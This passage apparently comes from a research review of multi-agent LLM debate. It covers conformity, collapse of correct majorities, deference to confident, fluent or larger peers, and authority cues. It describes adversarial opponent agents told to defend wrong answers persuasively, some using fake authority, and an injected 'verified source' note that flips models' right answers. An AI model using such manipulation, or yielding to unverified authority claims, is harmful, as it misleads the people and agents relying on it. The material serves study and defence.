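| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

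Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers raised losses by 47.3 points and unanimous right peers raised corrections by only 18.8 points, so Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The split condition exaggerates this gap because the right answer already has three of the six votes there and each wrong answer has one, so unanimity adds three votes for the right answer but five for a wrong one. Without the split baseline, the rates are 62.9% for losses and 51.5% for corrections, and Qwen2.5-7B shows no such gap.

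Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap may reflect harder questions, since they could measure corrections only on questions the model had got wrong. They also note that peers who give no reasons offer little help with a hard problem. But on the questions they had missed, the models followed unanimous peers about as readily to a wrong answer as to the right one. When all six peers backed one wrong answer, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers switched to it, compared with 51.5% when all six backed the right answer.

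Hao and colleagues found GPT-4o easier to correct than to mislead, but differences in study design explain much of the conflict. Their comparison covered only questions on which live copies disagreed, and it left out wrong agents that had no correct peer to learn from. In the split condition, the closest match in Qu and colleagues' experiment, models also corrected a larger share of their wrong answers (32.7%) than they lost of their right ones (15.6%). Those figures are pooled across models, though, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B lost more than they corrected.

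Qu and colleagues also had no re-ask control, and instability probably inflates some of their losses. In another test, the models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure and offered no answer. Neither team tried the other's design on its own models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from GPT-4o being a stronger model.

Asking for more reasoning did not make the models more selective about when to yield. Step-by-step reasoning cut losses of correct answers to unanimously wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect and revise cut those losses to 41.2%, but corrections by unanimously right peers also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. According to *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), any filter applied after an agent has revised its answer has the same weakness, because sorting harmful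 changes from beneficial ones amounts to knowing which answer was right.

### What debate did to whole panels

Scripted experiments don't show how often a right agent faces a wrong majority. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted the results of live debates in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Three copies of one model answered a question from MMLU-Pro, then debated for three rounds. They call it a collapse when the initial majority was right and the final majority was wrong, and a correction when the reverse happened.

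Final accuracy can hide both collapses and corrections. On 200 questions, a panel of GLM-4.6 agents started with 152 right majorities. Debate collapsed six of them and corrected five of the 48 wrong ones, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%. How often agents change their answers is also a poor guide to the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but debate collapsed 2.15% of Sonnet's right majorities and 8.46% of Llama's. Across 14 models, the collapse rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 47.56% for one of six Qwen models. Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had one collapse each in 200 debates.

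Li and colleagues then calculated that keeping the blind majority in 6,525 debates among four small open models would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.48 points. The published rates imply that debate corrected roughly a quarter of the wrong majorities and collapsed about 8% of the right ones. These panels were right only about half the time before debating, so they had many errors to fix. Selective rules did a little better. Most collapses (149 of 253) began in the first round, so they tried keeping the initial majority whenever that round overturned it. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, which included several models prone to collapse, this rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections.

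Some of the 804 corrections did not overturn a real majority, because three agents facing ten options can give three different answers. Li and colleagues broke such ties by taking the answer whose letter came first in the alphabet. In a follow-up with models that write out long reasoning before answering, they counted ties as undecided.

| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Right majorities that collapsed | Wrong majorities corrected | Accuracy before and after debate |
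|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18 of 656 (2.7%) | 16 of 317 (5.0%) | 65.6%, 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 754 (1.2%) | 7 of 212 (3.3%) | 75.4%, 76.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 (18.4%) | 42 of 344 (12.2%) | 47.2%, 47.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43 of 1,384 (3.1%) | 78 of 488 (16.0%) | 69.2%, 73.25% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 33 of 1,491 (2.2%) | 49 of 402 (12.2%) | 74.55%, 76.95% |

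With both Qwen3 models, debate turned slightly more correct majorities wrong than wrong majorities right, yet accuracy rose because some panels that began without a majority settled on the right answer. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, debate spoiled twice as many correct majorities as it fixed wrong ones, but accuracy was unchanged for the same reason.

### Debate against a second look alone

When a panel's wrong answer becomes right during debate, the agents may have learned from one another or simply benefited from the chance to answer again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these two effects using panels of ten copies of a model over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the reasoning and answers of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a further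 control, each agent read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math word problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult subjects in the MMLU exam.

| Questions | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
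| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU, hard subjects | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU, hard subjects | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, hard subjects | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate never beat self-correction, and it used two to about three and a half times as much text. In five of the six rows, agents did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' work on the problem they were solving.

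The most extreme result in the table is also the least reliable. On GSM-Hard, debating Ministral agents abandoned right answers 70.0% of the time, which Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute to fragile reasoning in a crowded prompt. But they capped replies at 350 tokens (words or word fragments), and the published counts average about 338 tokens per Ministral agent in the last round of debate, so many replies probably ran out of space before reaching the final answer. The researchers had already raised the cap to 1,024 tokens for the MMLU questions because Ministral's short replies were failing there.

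The other differences are small. All but one row are based on 100 questions, and the margins of error treat three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found no statistically significant difference between debate and self-correction.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar comparison. Across 12 settings, agents that revised privately were 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate than agents that debated. Ties again explain most of the gap, because panels of three that revise privately often end without a majority, and the study counted those panels as wrong. When Li and colleagues gave ties partial credit, equal to the chance that a random pick would be right, the difference shrank to between 1.62 points in favour of debate and 0.38 points in favour of private revision. Panels of ten have fewer ties, and Bertalanič and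 Fortuna broke theirs by adding up the agents' stated confidence. For copies of one model, then, peers seem to add little accuracy beyond what private revision provides, which fits the equal scores that Hao and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

Debate reliably produced agreement. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen2.5-7B agents ended on the same answer after debating, compared with 73.0% after correcting themselves alone. However, the debating panels were right slightly less often, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the less accurate panels more.

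## Deferring to confident, fluent or more capable peers

An agent that reads its peers' answers may give more weight to a peer that sounds certain, writes at length or runs on a stronger model. Deference means giving a statement more weight than its content supports because of who makes it or how confidently they make it. Agents may also defer to titles and credentials, but one agent can dominate a panel even when no agent on it holds a title.

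Deferring to a peer makes sense when its manner is evidence of its accuracy. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions answers yes, and an equally accurate, independent peer answers no, so the odds are even. If the peer also says it is certain, and it is right 95% of the time when it says so, the odds become 19 to 4 in its favour and the agent should switch. But if the peer is right 80% of the time whether or not it claims certainty, the odds stay even and the claim gives the agent no reason to switch. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that an agent is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

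A stronger model is usually more accurate, so it also makes sense for an agent with no other information to follow it. But agents usually see only their peers' text, and a strong model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, either by mistake or because someone told it to.

### One agent that decides after hearing five peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent, the representative, make the final decision after reading five peers' answers and reasons. Honest peers answered the question, while opponents were told to defend one particular wrong answer as persuasively as they could. Ko and colleagues varied the number of opponents, the model behind them, and the length and style of their arguments.

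The questions came from three sets. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Some of its questions contain the answer, and in others the right answer is that it can't be determined. MetaTool tests whether a model can tell if a request needs an outside tool, and if so which one. The third set was 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro. The six main models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025.

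The representative's instructions encouraged it to follow its peers by telling it to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice. It also couldn't see any earlier answer of its own, and Ni and Zou found that this could make some models yield far more often.

The number of opponents had the largest effect. Across all the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o was right 55.9% of the time alone and 60.7% with five honest peers. Its accuracy fell to 56.8% when two of the five were opponents, 48.8% with three and 25.2% with all five. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, went from 41.6% with honest peers to 0.5% with five opponents. With three opponents, GPT-4o still did much better than a simple majority vote, which would be wrong every time because all three opponents backed the same wrong answer.

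OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that can reason at length before answering, still showed the effect. It was right on 99.0% of BBQ's unanswerable questions about race with no opponents, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. When the text contained the answer, the figures were 99.5%, 88.4% and 71.7%.

To test how the opponents' ability affects the representative, Ko and colleagues kept the representative fixed and changed the model behind its opponents. The table shows how often the representative was right when it faced three opponents.

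| Representative and questions | Qwen2.5-7B opponents | Qwen2.5-14B opponents | GPT-4o mini opponents | GPT-4o opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ | 75.0% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 29.9% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether to use a tool | 46.4% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, which tool to use | 69.5% | 61.4% | 66.3% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BBQ | 78.9% | 69.4% | 74.1% | 72.4% |
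| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 37.4% | 31.3% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, whether to use a tool | 39.0% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, which tool to use | 66.0% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 56.1% |

Replacing the 7B opponents with 14B ones lowered the representative's score by 5 to 30 points. The effect of ability is less clear across model families. GPT-4o is stronger than either Qwen model, but it lowered the score less than Qwen2.5-14B did in five of the eight rows. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find text from their own model family more persuasive. GPT-4o may also be worse at arguing for something false, or less willing to do it. In this experiment, ability means skill at defending a wrong answer, and model size is only a rough guide to that.

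Replacing one 7B opponent with a more capable 14B opponent had little effect on accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the 14B representative's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.7%, and the 7B representative's from 38.8% to 37.6%. The largest loss was about six points, when the 7B representative had to choose a tool.

Ko and colleagues had a single opponent expand its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the honest peers kept to one sentence. When the BBQ text contained the answer, the 14B representative lost 9.5 points on questions about gender and 10.2 on questions about race. It lost at most 0.2 points when the text didn't contain the answer. The 7B representative lost three to four points on both kinds of question. On MMLU-Pro, the 14B model lost 0.7 points and the 7B model lost 1.9.

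In one case, the text described a man who had just started counselling at a crisis centre and a woman who was an experienced therapist there. The question was who provides counselling. Several peers each correctly named the woman in one sentence, while one opponent took five sentences to argue that the text didn't give enough information. The representative agreed with the opponent.

Ko and colleagues take such results as evidence that agents mistake length for competence. But a longer text usually contains more arguments as well as more words, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The generic text that Hao and colleagues tried came closer to testing the effect of length alone, and it swayed some models but not others.

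Style had the weakest and least consistent effect. Three opponents stressed their own credibility, their logic, or the reader's emotions. None of these styles reliably lowered the 7B representative's accuracy, and on some BBQ questions its accuracy rose. The 14B representative lost accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group when opponents stressed credibility or logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to seven points on BBQ's unanswerable questions, but not on questions where the text contained the answer.

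These differences probably understate the effect of style, because the opponents in the comparison group were also told to sound convincing, and one version of their instructions allowed them to rely on "fake authority". Ko and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to sophisticated persuasion, but for style they compared only two sizes of one model.

### One larger model against two smaller ones

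In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the influence of greater numbers with that of greater ability. They ran more than 2,500 debates on five contested topics, such as universal basic income and the death penalty. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the most persuasive debater. The study used four pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model: GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and two pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

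When shown balanced summaries, GPT-4o favoured equal-pay laws 80% of the time and opposed them 1% of the time. To cancel out this bias, Choi and colleagues ran every match-up twice, swapping the sides the second time.

When one agent on a larger model debated two on a smaller one, the neutral agent sided with the lone agent in about 62% of turns on average (57.8% when the lone agent argued against the proposal and 66.3% when it argued for it). When all the debaters used the same model, two agents won 62% to 65% of turns against one. The lone agent on the larger model therefore won about as often as a pair did when the models were equal, so the larger model more than made up for being outnumbered.

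The averages over the four pairs hide one much more lopsided pair. By the published counts, Qwen2.5-7B won about 83% of turns in one-against-one debates with Qwen2.5-3B, while the larger model won only 57% to 63% in the other three pairs. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to the poor quality of the 3B model's arguments. That pair probably also raises the average for one against two, so the lone agent's advantage may be much smaller between competent models. When Choi and colleagues reworded the topics to favour the other side, the larger model's average share of turns in one-against-one debates fell from about 67% to 57%.

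It is also unclear how much of this is deference, because the neutral agent's task was to pick the most persuasive debater, and a larger model may have argued better. These questions have no agreed answer, so nobody can check whether the neutral agent was misled. The result matters most for an agent legislature, where a member running on a stronger model could win votes out of proportion to the number of people or agents it represents.

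### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

Agents could avoid some of these problems if a peer's stated confidence were a reliable guide to how much to trust it, but debating agents tend to be overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the estimates of two well-calibrated debaters should average 50.

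Debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning began at 72.9% and rose to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. A belief that they had drawn a weaker opponent can't fully explain this, because confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable. When the instructions also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average estimate began at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

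The timing of the question may explain part of the rise in confidence. Each model estimated its chances of winning right after writing a speech, before its opponent had answered it and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. Still, a careful debater would allow for the speech it hadn't seen. Prompting helped somewhat. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why their opponent could win, confidence rose only about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

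Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models' did. If nearly every agent reports between 65% and 80%, the number does little to help a listener choose between them. Prasad and Nguyen also found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size or benchmark scores.

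These figures measure success at arguing an assigned side, not at being right. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) measured confidence on questions with known answers. Two open reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, worked through 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, they exchanged replies for up to four rounds in total.

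The models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and neither ever reported confidence below 60%. This is partly because the first speaker was instructed to be confident. Confidence was somewhat lower on harder questions, but it gave almost no indication of whether a given answer was right.

In Vamosi and Forkert's study, agents changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert caution that the cause is unclear, because more confident critiques may contain better arguments or the agents may be responding to the stated confidence itself. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the critique fixed and changing only the stated confidence, but they did not do this.

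Agents that changed their answer also tended to become more confident in the new one, and agents that kept their answer lost no confidence after criticism. In a larger panel, this could make one confident mistake look better supported than it is. An agent that adopted the mistake would pass it on with a high confidence score, and a third agent would then see two confident agents instead of one.

Giving way still helped on the whole, as debate raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. In 577 cases, the first speaker was wrong with more than 90% confidence and its peer corrected it. Qwen3 wrote longer and more direct replies, with a median of 739 characters against 249, and the DeepSeek model gave way more often than Qwen3 did. Since Qwen3 was also more accurate, following the more fluent speaker was usually a good policy for this pair. Vamosi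 and Forkert did not test each model reconsidering alone, so some of the gain may come from answering a second time.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

If stated confidence misleads because it doesn't track accuracy, developers can try to correct agents' confidence scores afterwards or train agents to report more accurate ones. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) took the first approach, with limited gains. Zhu and colleagues object that correcting the scores does not teach agents how to use one another's confidence. They instead trained agents both to report calibrated confidence and to take account of it in debate.

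Each agent in their design gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. During training, the agent earns a reward proportional to

z × log(w) + (1 − z) × log(1 − w),

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and w is the confidence score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it reports 0.7, its average reward is 0.7 × log(0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.3) = −0.61. If it reports 0.95, the average falls to −0.93, because the rare confident mistakes cost so much. A further reward for answering correctly after reading the peers' answers and scores teaches the agent when to trust them.

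To show why this should help, Zhu and colleagues start from a mathematical model by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, who attributed most of debate's gains to voting in a 2025 audit. Each agent keeps a count of marks for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of its marks. After each round, it adds one mark for every answer it reads, including its own. Suppose five identical agents each have three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three answer correctly and two don't, which brings each agent's marks to six and four. Each is still right 60% of the time, so in this model debate neither helps nor hurts on average.

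Zhu and colleagues replace the single mark with the speaker's confidence:

new chance of the right answer = (old tally for the right answer + total confidence behind it) ÷ (whole old tally + total confidence of all agents).

If the three right agents report a confidence of 0.8 and the two wrong ones 0.4, the chance of a right answer rises to (3 + 2.4) ÷ (5 + 3.2), or 66%. If everyone reports 0.8, it stays at 60%. If the wrong agents report 0.8 and the right ones 0.4, it falls to 54%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the chance rises on average as long as more confident answers are more likely to be right. Real agents don't keep tallies, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out much of what agents do, such as rethinking a problem for themselves.

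They tested the method with five copies of a model debating for five turns, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. They trained the agents on the first four question sets in the table and kept the last two for testing.

| Questions | Qwen: vote | Qwen: ordinary debate | Qwen: debate with confidence | Llama: vote | Llama: ordinary debate | Llama: debate with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
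| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.8% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 76.2% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

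Debate with trained confidence beat ordinary debate in all twelve comparisons, by 1.1 to 8.4 points. Its gains over a blind majority vote were mostly smaller, ranging from -0.1 to 6.2 points, and the largest came on the two sets the agents hadn't trained on.

Training may also have made the agents better at choosing answers, regardless of how they used the confidence scores. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training another version only to pick the best answer, with no reward for calibrated confidence. Both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers. The version rewarded for calibrated confidence was more accurate in eleven of twelve comparisons, but in ten of the twelve the difference was 2.2 points or less. Calibrated confidence seems to help these small models, though by less than the comparison with ordinary debate suggests.

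All the agents in these debates were copies with the same training. Panels that mix models from different developers would be harder, because a score of 9 may mean different things coming from different models. An agent trained to trust high scores could also be easier to mislead than an untrained one. If one of Ko and colleagues' opponents joined the panel and always reported 10, their training would lead the agents to give its wrong answer the most weight.

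## Deferring to titles and cited authority

An agent can also gain influence from an authority cue, which is a title, credential or description, such as "judge", "expert" or "verified source", attached to a speaker or a claim. How much the cue counts as evidence depends on who attached it. If a hospital gives the title "senior clinician" only to agents that have done well on past cases, their colleagues have good reason to give their opinions extra weight. The title provides no such reason if anyone can type it into a message.

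A speaker may hold an office, such as judge or foreman, that gives them the authority to settle a matter but doesn't make them right about the facts. A speaker may instead cite a trusted source outside the conversation, and a good source's record does bear on whether the claim is true. In a dispute, one party may outrank the other, but that party also wants to win.

In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven distinguished five bases of power. Legitimate power rests on an accepted right to give directions, referent power on respect for someone and the wish to be like them, and expert power on the belief that someone knows more. Reward power depends on being able to give benefits, and coercive power on being able to punish.

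### Nine titles and a member of the public

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, gave agents titles based on three of these types. (This is not the team that had larger models debate smaller ones.) Judge, Foreman and Management stood for legitimate power, Supervisor, Leader and Mentor for referent power, and Specialist, Expert and Attorney for expert power. An agent called General Public spoke first in a 12-turn discussion with one titled agent, and the two had to decide which of two pieces of writing was better. The researchers changed only the name in the instructions, so even the Judge was told that it was interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation.

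At several points, each agent scored both texts out of ten, and these scores were kept out of the conversation. The text with the higher score counted as the agent's choice, and equal scores counted as neutral. Choi and colleagues compared the titled agent's choice at turn 2, right after it first spoke, with General Public's choice at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. Agreement is the share of text pairs on which the two choices match. A rise in agreement after turn 1 means General Public moved towards the titled agent's position.

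Two agents can agree often by luck, for instance if both usually prefer the longer text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two agents each choose the longer text 70% of the time, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs by chance. An observed agreement of 79% gives a kappa of 0.21 ÷ 0.42 = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

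The table shows five of the nine titles for GPT-4o on the 80 text pairs of a set called FairEval.

| Title | Agreement at turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 12 | Kappa at turns 1 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 86.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.71, 0.68 |
| Foreman | 66.3% | 70.0% | 73.8% | 0.43, 0.54 |
| Supervisor | 66.3% | 76.3% | 73.8% | 0.38, 0.50 |
| Expert | 70.0% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 0.49, 0.58 |
| Attorney | 60.0% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 0.32, 0.46 |

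The General Public agent moved towards the Expert and slightly away from the Judge. Most of the movement came by turn 4, and eight more turns added little. Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones, and suggest that knowledge and trust matter more than rank in evaluation tasks.

These changes are small, since the Judge's loss is one of the 80 pairs and the Expert's gain is five. General Public initially disagreed with the Judge on only 11 pairs and with the Expert on 24, so the Judge had fewer disagreements to win. The grouping of titles is also debatable, because a foreman and a supervisor do much the same job.

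The ranking of titles also depends on the model. The next table gives the average rise in agreement between turns 1 and 4 for each type of title, calculated from the published figures. The averages that Choi and colleagues quote for GPT-4o on FairEval differ slightly, but the order is the same. Topical-Chat is a set of 60 text pairs, and DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model from early 2025.

| Model and texts | Legitimate titles | Referent titles | Expert titles |
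|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 points | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues say that the pattern also appears in DeepSeek R1, but it doesn't in these figures. On Topical-Chat, agreement rose most for the legitimate titles, partly because agreement with the expert titles started higher and reached 100%.

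Much of the difference between the models comes from neutral answers. The titled agent scored the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases on GPT-4o, and in 6% or fewer on DeepSeek R1. When GPT-4o's titled agent was neutral on a FairEval pair, General Public was almost never neutral too at turn 4. When the titled agent took a side, General Public usually came to agree. On Topical-Chat, agreement rose from 55.3% to 97.4% with a Judge that took a side and from 48.7% to 94.9% with an Expert that did, so the two moved GPT-4o by about the same amount.

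Choi and colleagues infer that neutral statements have no influence. Their measure can't quite establish this, because it compares General Public's later choices only with the titled agent's choice at turn 2. If the two agents moved from a tie to the same preference through discussion, the measure would count General Public as not having followed.

### When only the label changes

A titled agent may argue differently from an untitled one, so Choi and colleagues controlled for this in a second experiment. They recorded conversations between two General Public agents, gave the second speaker one of the nine titles without changing its words, and collected the scores again. The table gives agreement on FairEval at turns 1 and 12.

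| Label on the second speaker | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General Public | 91.3%, 97.5% | 93.8%, 98.7% |
| Judge | 53.8%, 60.0% | 87.5%, 98.8% |
| Supervisor | 65.0%, 71.3% | 86.3%, 97.5% |
| Expert | 65.0%, 70.0% | 85.0%, 100.0% |

With GPT-4o, a titled speaker ended up with far less agreement than an untitled one, and with DeepSeek R1, about the same. If titles made listeners defer, the titled speaker should have ended up with more. The main effect of the title was at the start, where the second agent matched General Public's opening choice less often.

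Choi and colleagues attribute this to a change in the titled agent. An untitled second speaker tends to go along with whoever spoke first, while a titled one sticks to its own view. The General Public agent is flexible with everyone, so the pair ends up closer to the titled agent's position. On this account, the title can have this effect even if the listener has no special respect for it.

This is plausible, but Choi and colleagues recorded the titled agent's choice only once, at turn 2, so they didn't measure whether it held that position through the next ten turns. Ties also account for part of the gap. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o's relabelled Judge was neutral on 31 of the 80 FairEval pairs and its Expert on 24. Whenever either one wasn't neutral, General Public agreed with it at turn 4. With GPT-4o, the title may therefore have made the second agent more hesitant on some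 pairs and more independent on others.

Each conversation in the study has two agents. The study uses two models because three others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to repeat themselves over 12 turns. Choi and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no right answer, because agents that converge on a correct answer may be following the evidence and not the title. A drawback is that the General Public agent may have moved towards the better text.

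### A note from a "verified source"

Questions with known answers show whether authority leads a model into error. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two options and asked for a one-sentence answer. They then asked the same questions again with an added note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the wrong option. Their flip rate is the share of questions a model got right without the note and wrong with it.

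The note led seven of the eight models to abandon 45% to 88% of their right answers. Among the commercial models, the rate was 44.7% for GPT-5.4, 87.5% for Grok-4.20 and 0.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Gemini's rate covers only the roughly three-quarters of its replies that the scoring program could read. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 44.9% for Qwen3.5-27B to 82.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B. Most of these models are much newer than the ones in most conformity experiments, so the problem persists in stronger models, though Gemini's result suggests that it can go away.

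The questions covered familiar facts. When shown the note, Qwen3.5 changed its answer for the third colour of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, and OLMo-3.1 changed its count of human ribs from 24 to 22.

Kumar and Chopra didn't ask each question twice without the note, so some flips may have happened only because the model was asked again. This matters most for OLMo-3.1, which got 53.2% of the two-option questions wrong without the note and may have been guessing on many of them. Instability of this kind can't explain the results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, which were wrong less than 10% of the time without the note.

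As with a confident peer, following a verified source is sensible if its record is better than the model's own. GPT-5.4 was right on about 92% of the plain questions, so it should usually defer to a source that is right 99% of the time. But nothing in the prompt showed that the source had been checked. The models trusted the word "verified" as if it reflected a real check, even on questions where they should have relied on their own knowledge.

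Kumar and Chopra gave the five open models the same question and wrong answer but varied how strongly the note endorsed the answer. In every model, a hedged note ("One source suggests") produced the fewest flips and the verified source produced the most. Gemma-4 was wrong about 13% of the time with the hedged wording, 21% with "It is strongly suggested", and 66% to 67% with two versions of the verified source. Hu and Qu had found that attributing a repeated answer to "Person 1" through "Person 6" did not make it more influential. A verified source appears to give a reason to believe a claim, which an anonymous person does not.

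Other work on expertise has found mostly similar results. According to Kumar and Chopra, *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that misleading endorsements become more persuasive as the endorser's stated expertise rises, and a related study found the same for professional rank in medical questions. Kumar and Chopra also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a user's stated expertise had little effect by itself, and first-person claims swayed models more than third-person ones.

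### Why agreeing with a source differs from agreeing with a user

Developers already train models to resist sycophancy, and a model that has learned to ignore a user's false claim might also ignore a source's. Kumar and Chopra compared the two on the same questions by replacing the note with a user message that said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" and gave the same wrong option. The table shows how many percentage points each message added to the share of wrong answers.

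| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 barely reacted to the user's claim but often followed the source. Among the other three models, the user's claim had 85% of the source's effect in Qwen3.5 and 75% in OLMo-3.1, while OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. The comparison is slightly uneven because "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified".

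Kumar and Chopra checked whether the two kinds of agreement differ inside a model. They averaged the lists of numbers that each layer produces over many prompts with the false source note, did the same for prompts without it, and took the difference as the pattern for following a source. They built a pattern for following a user in the same way, then removed one pattern or the other while the model answered. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each model followed the wrong answer.

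| Model | Pattern removed | Following a wrong source | Following a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

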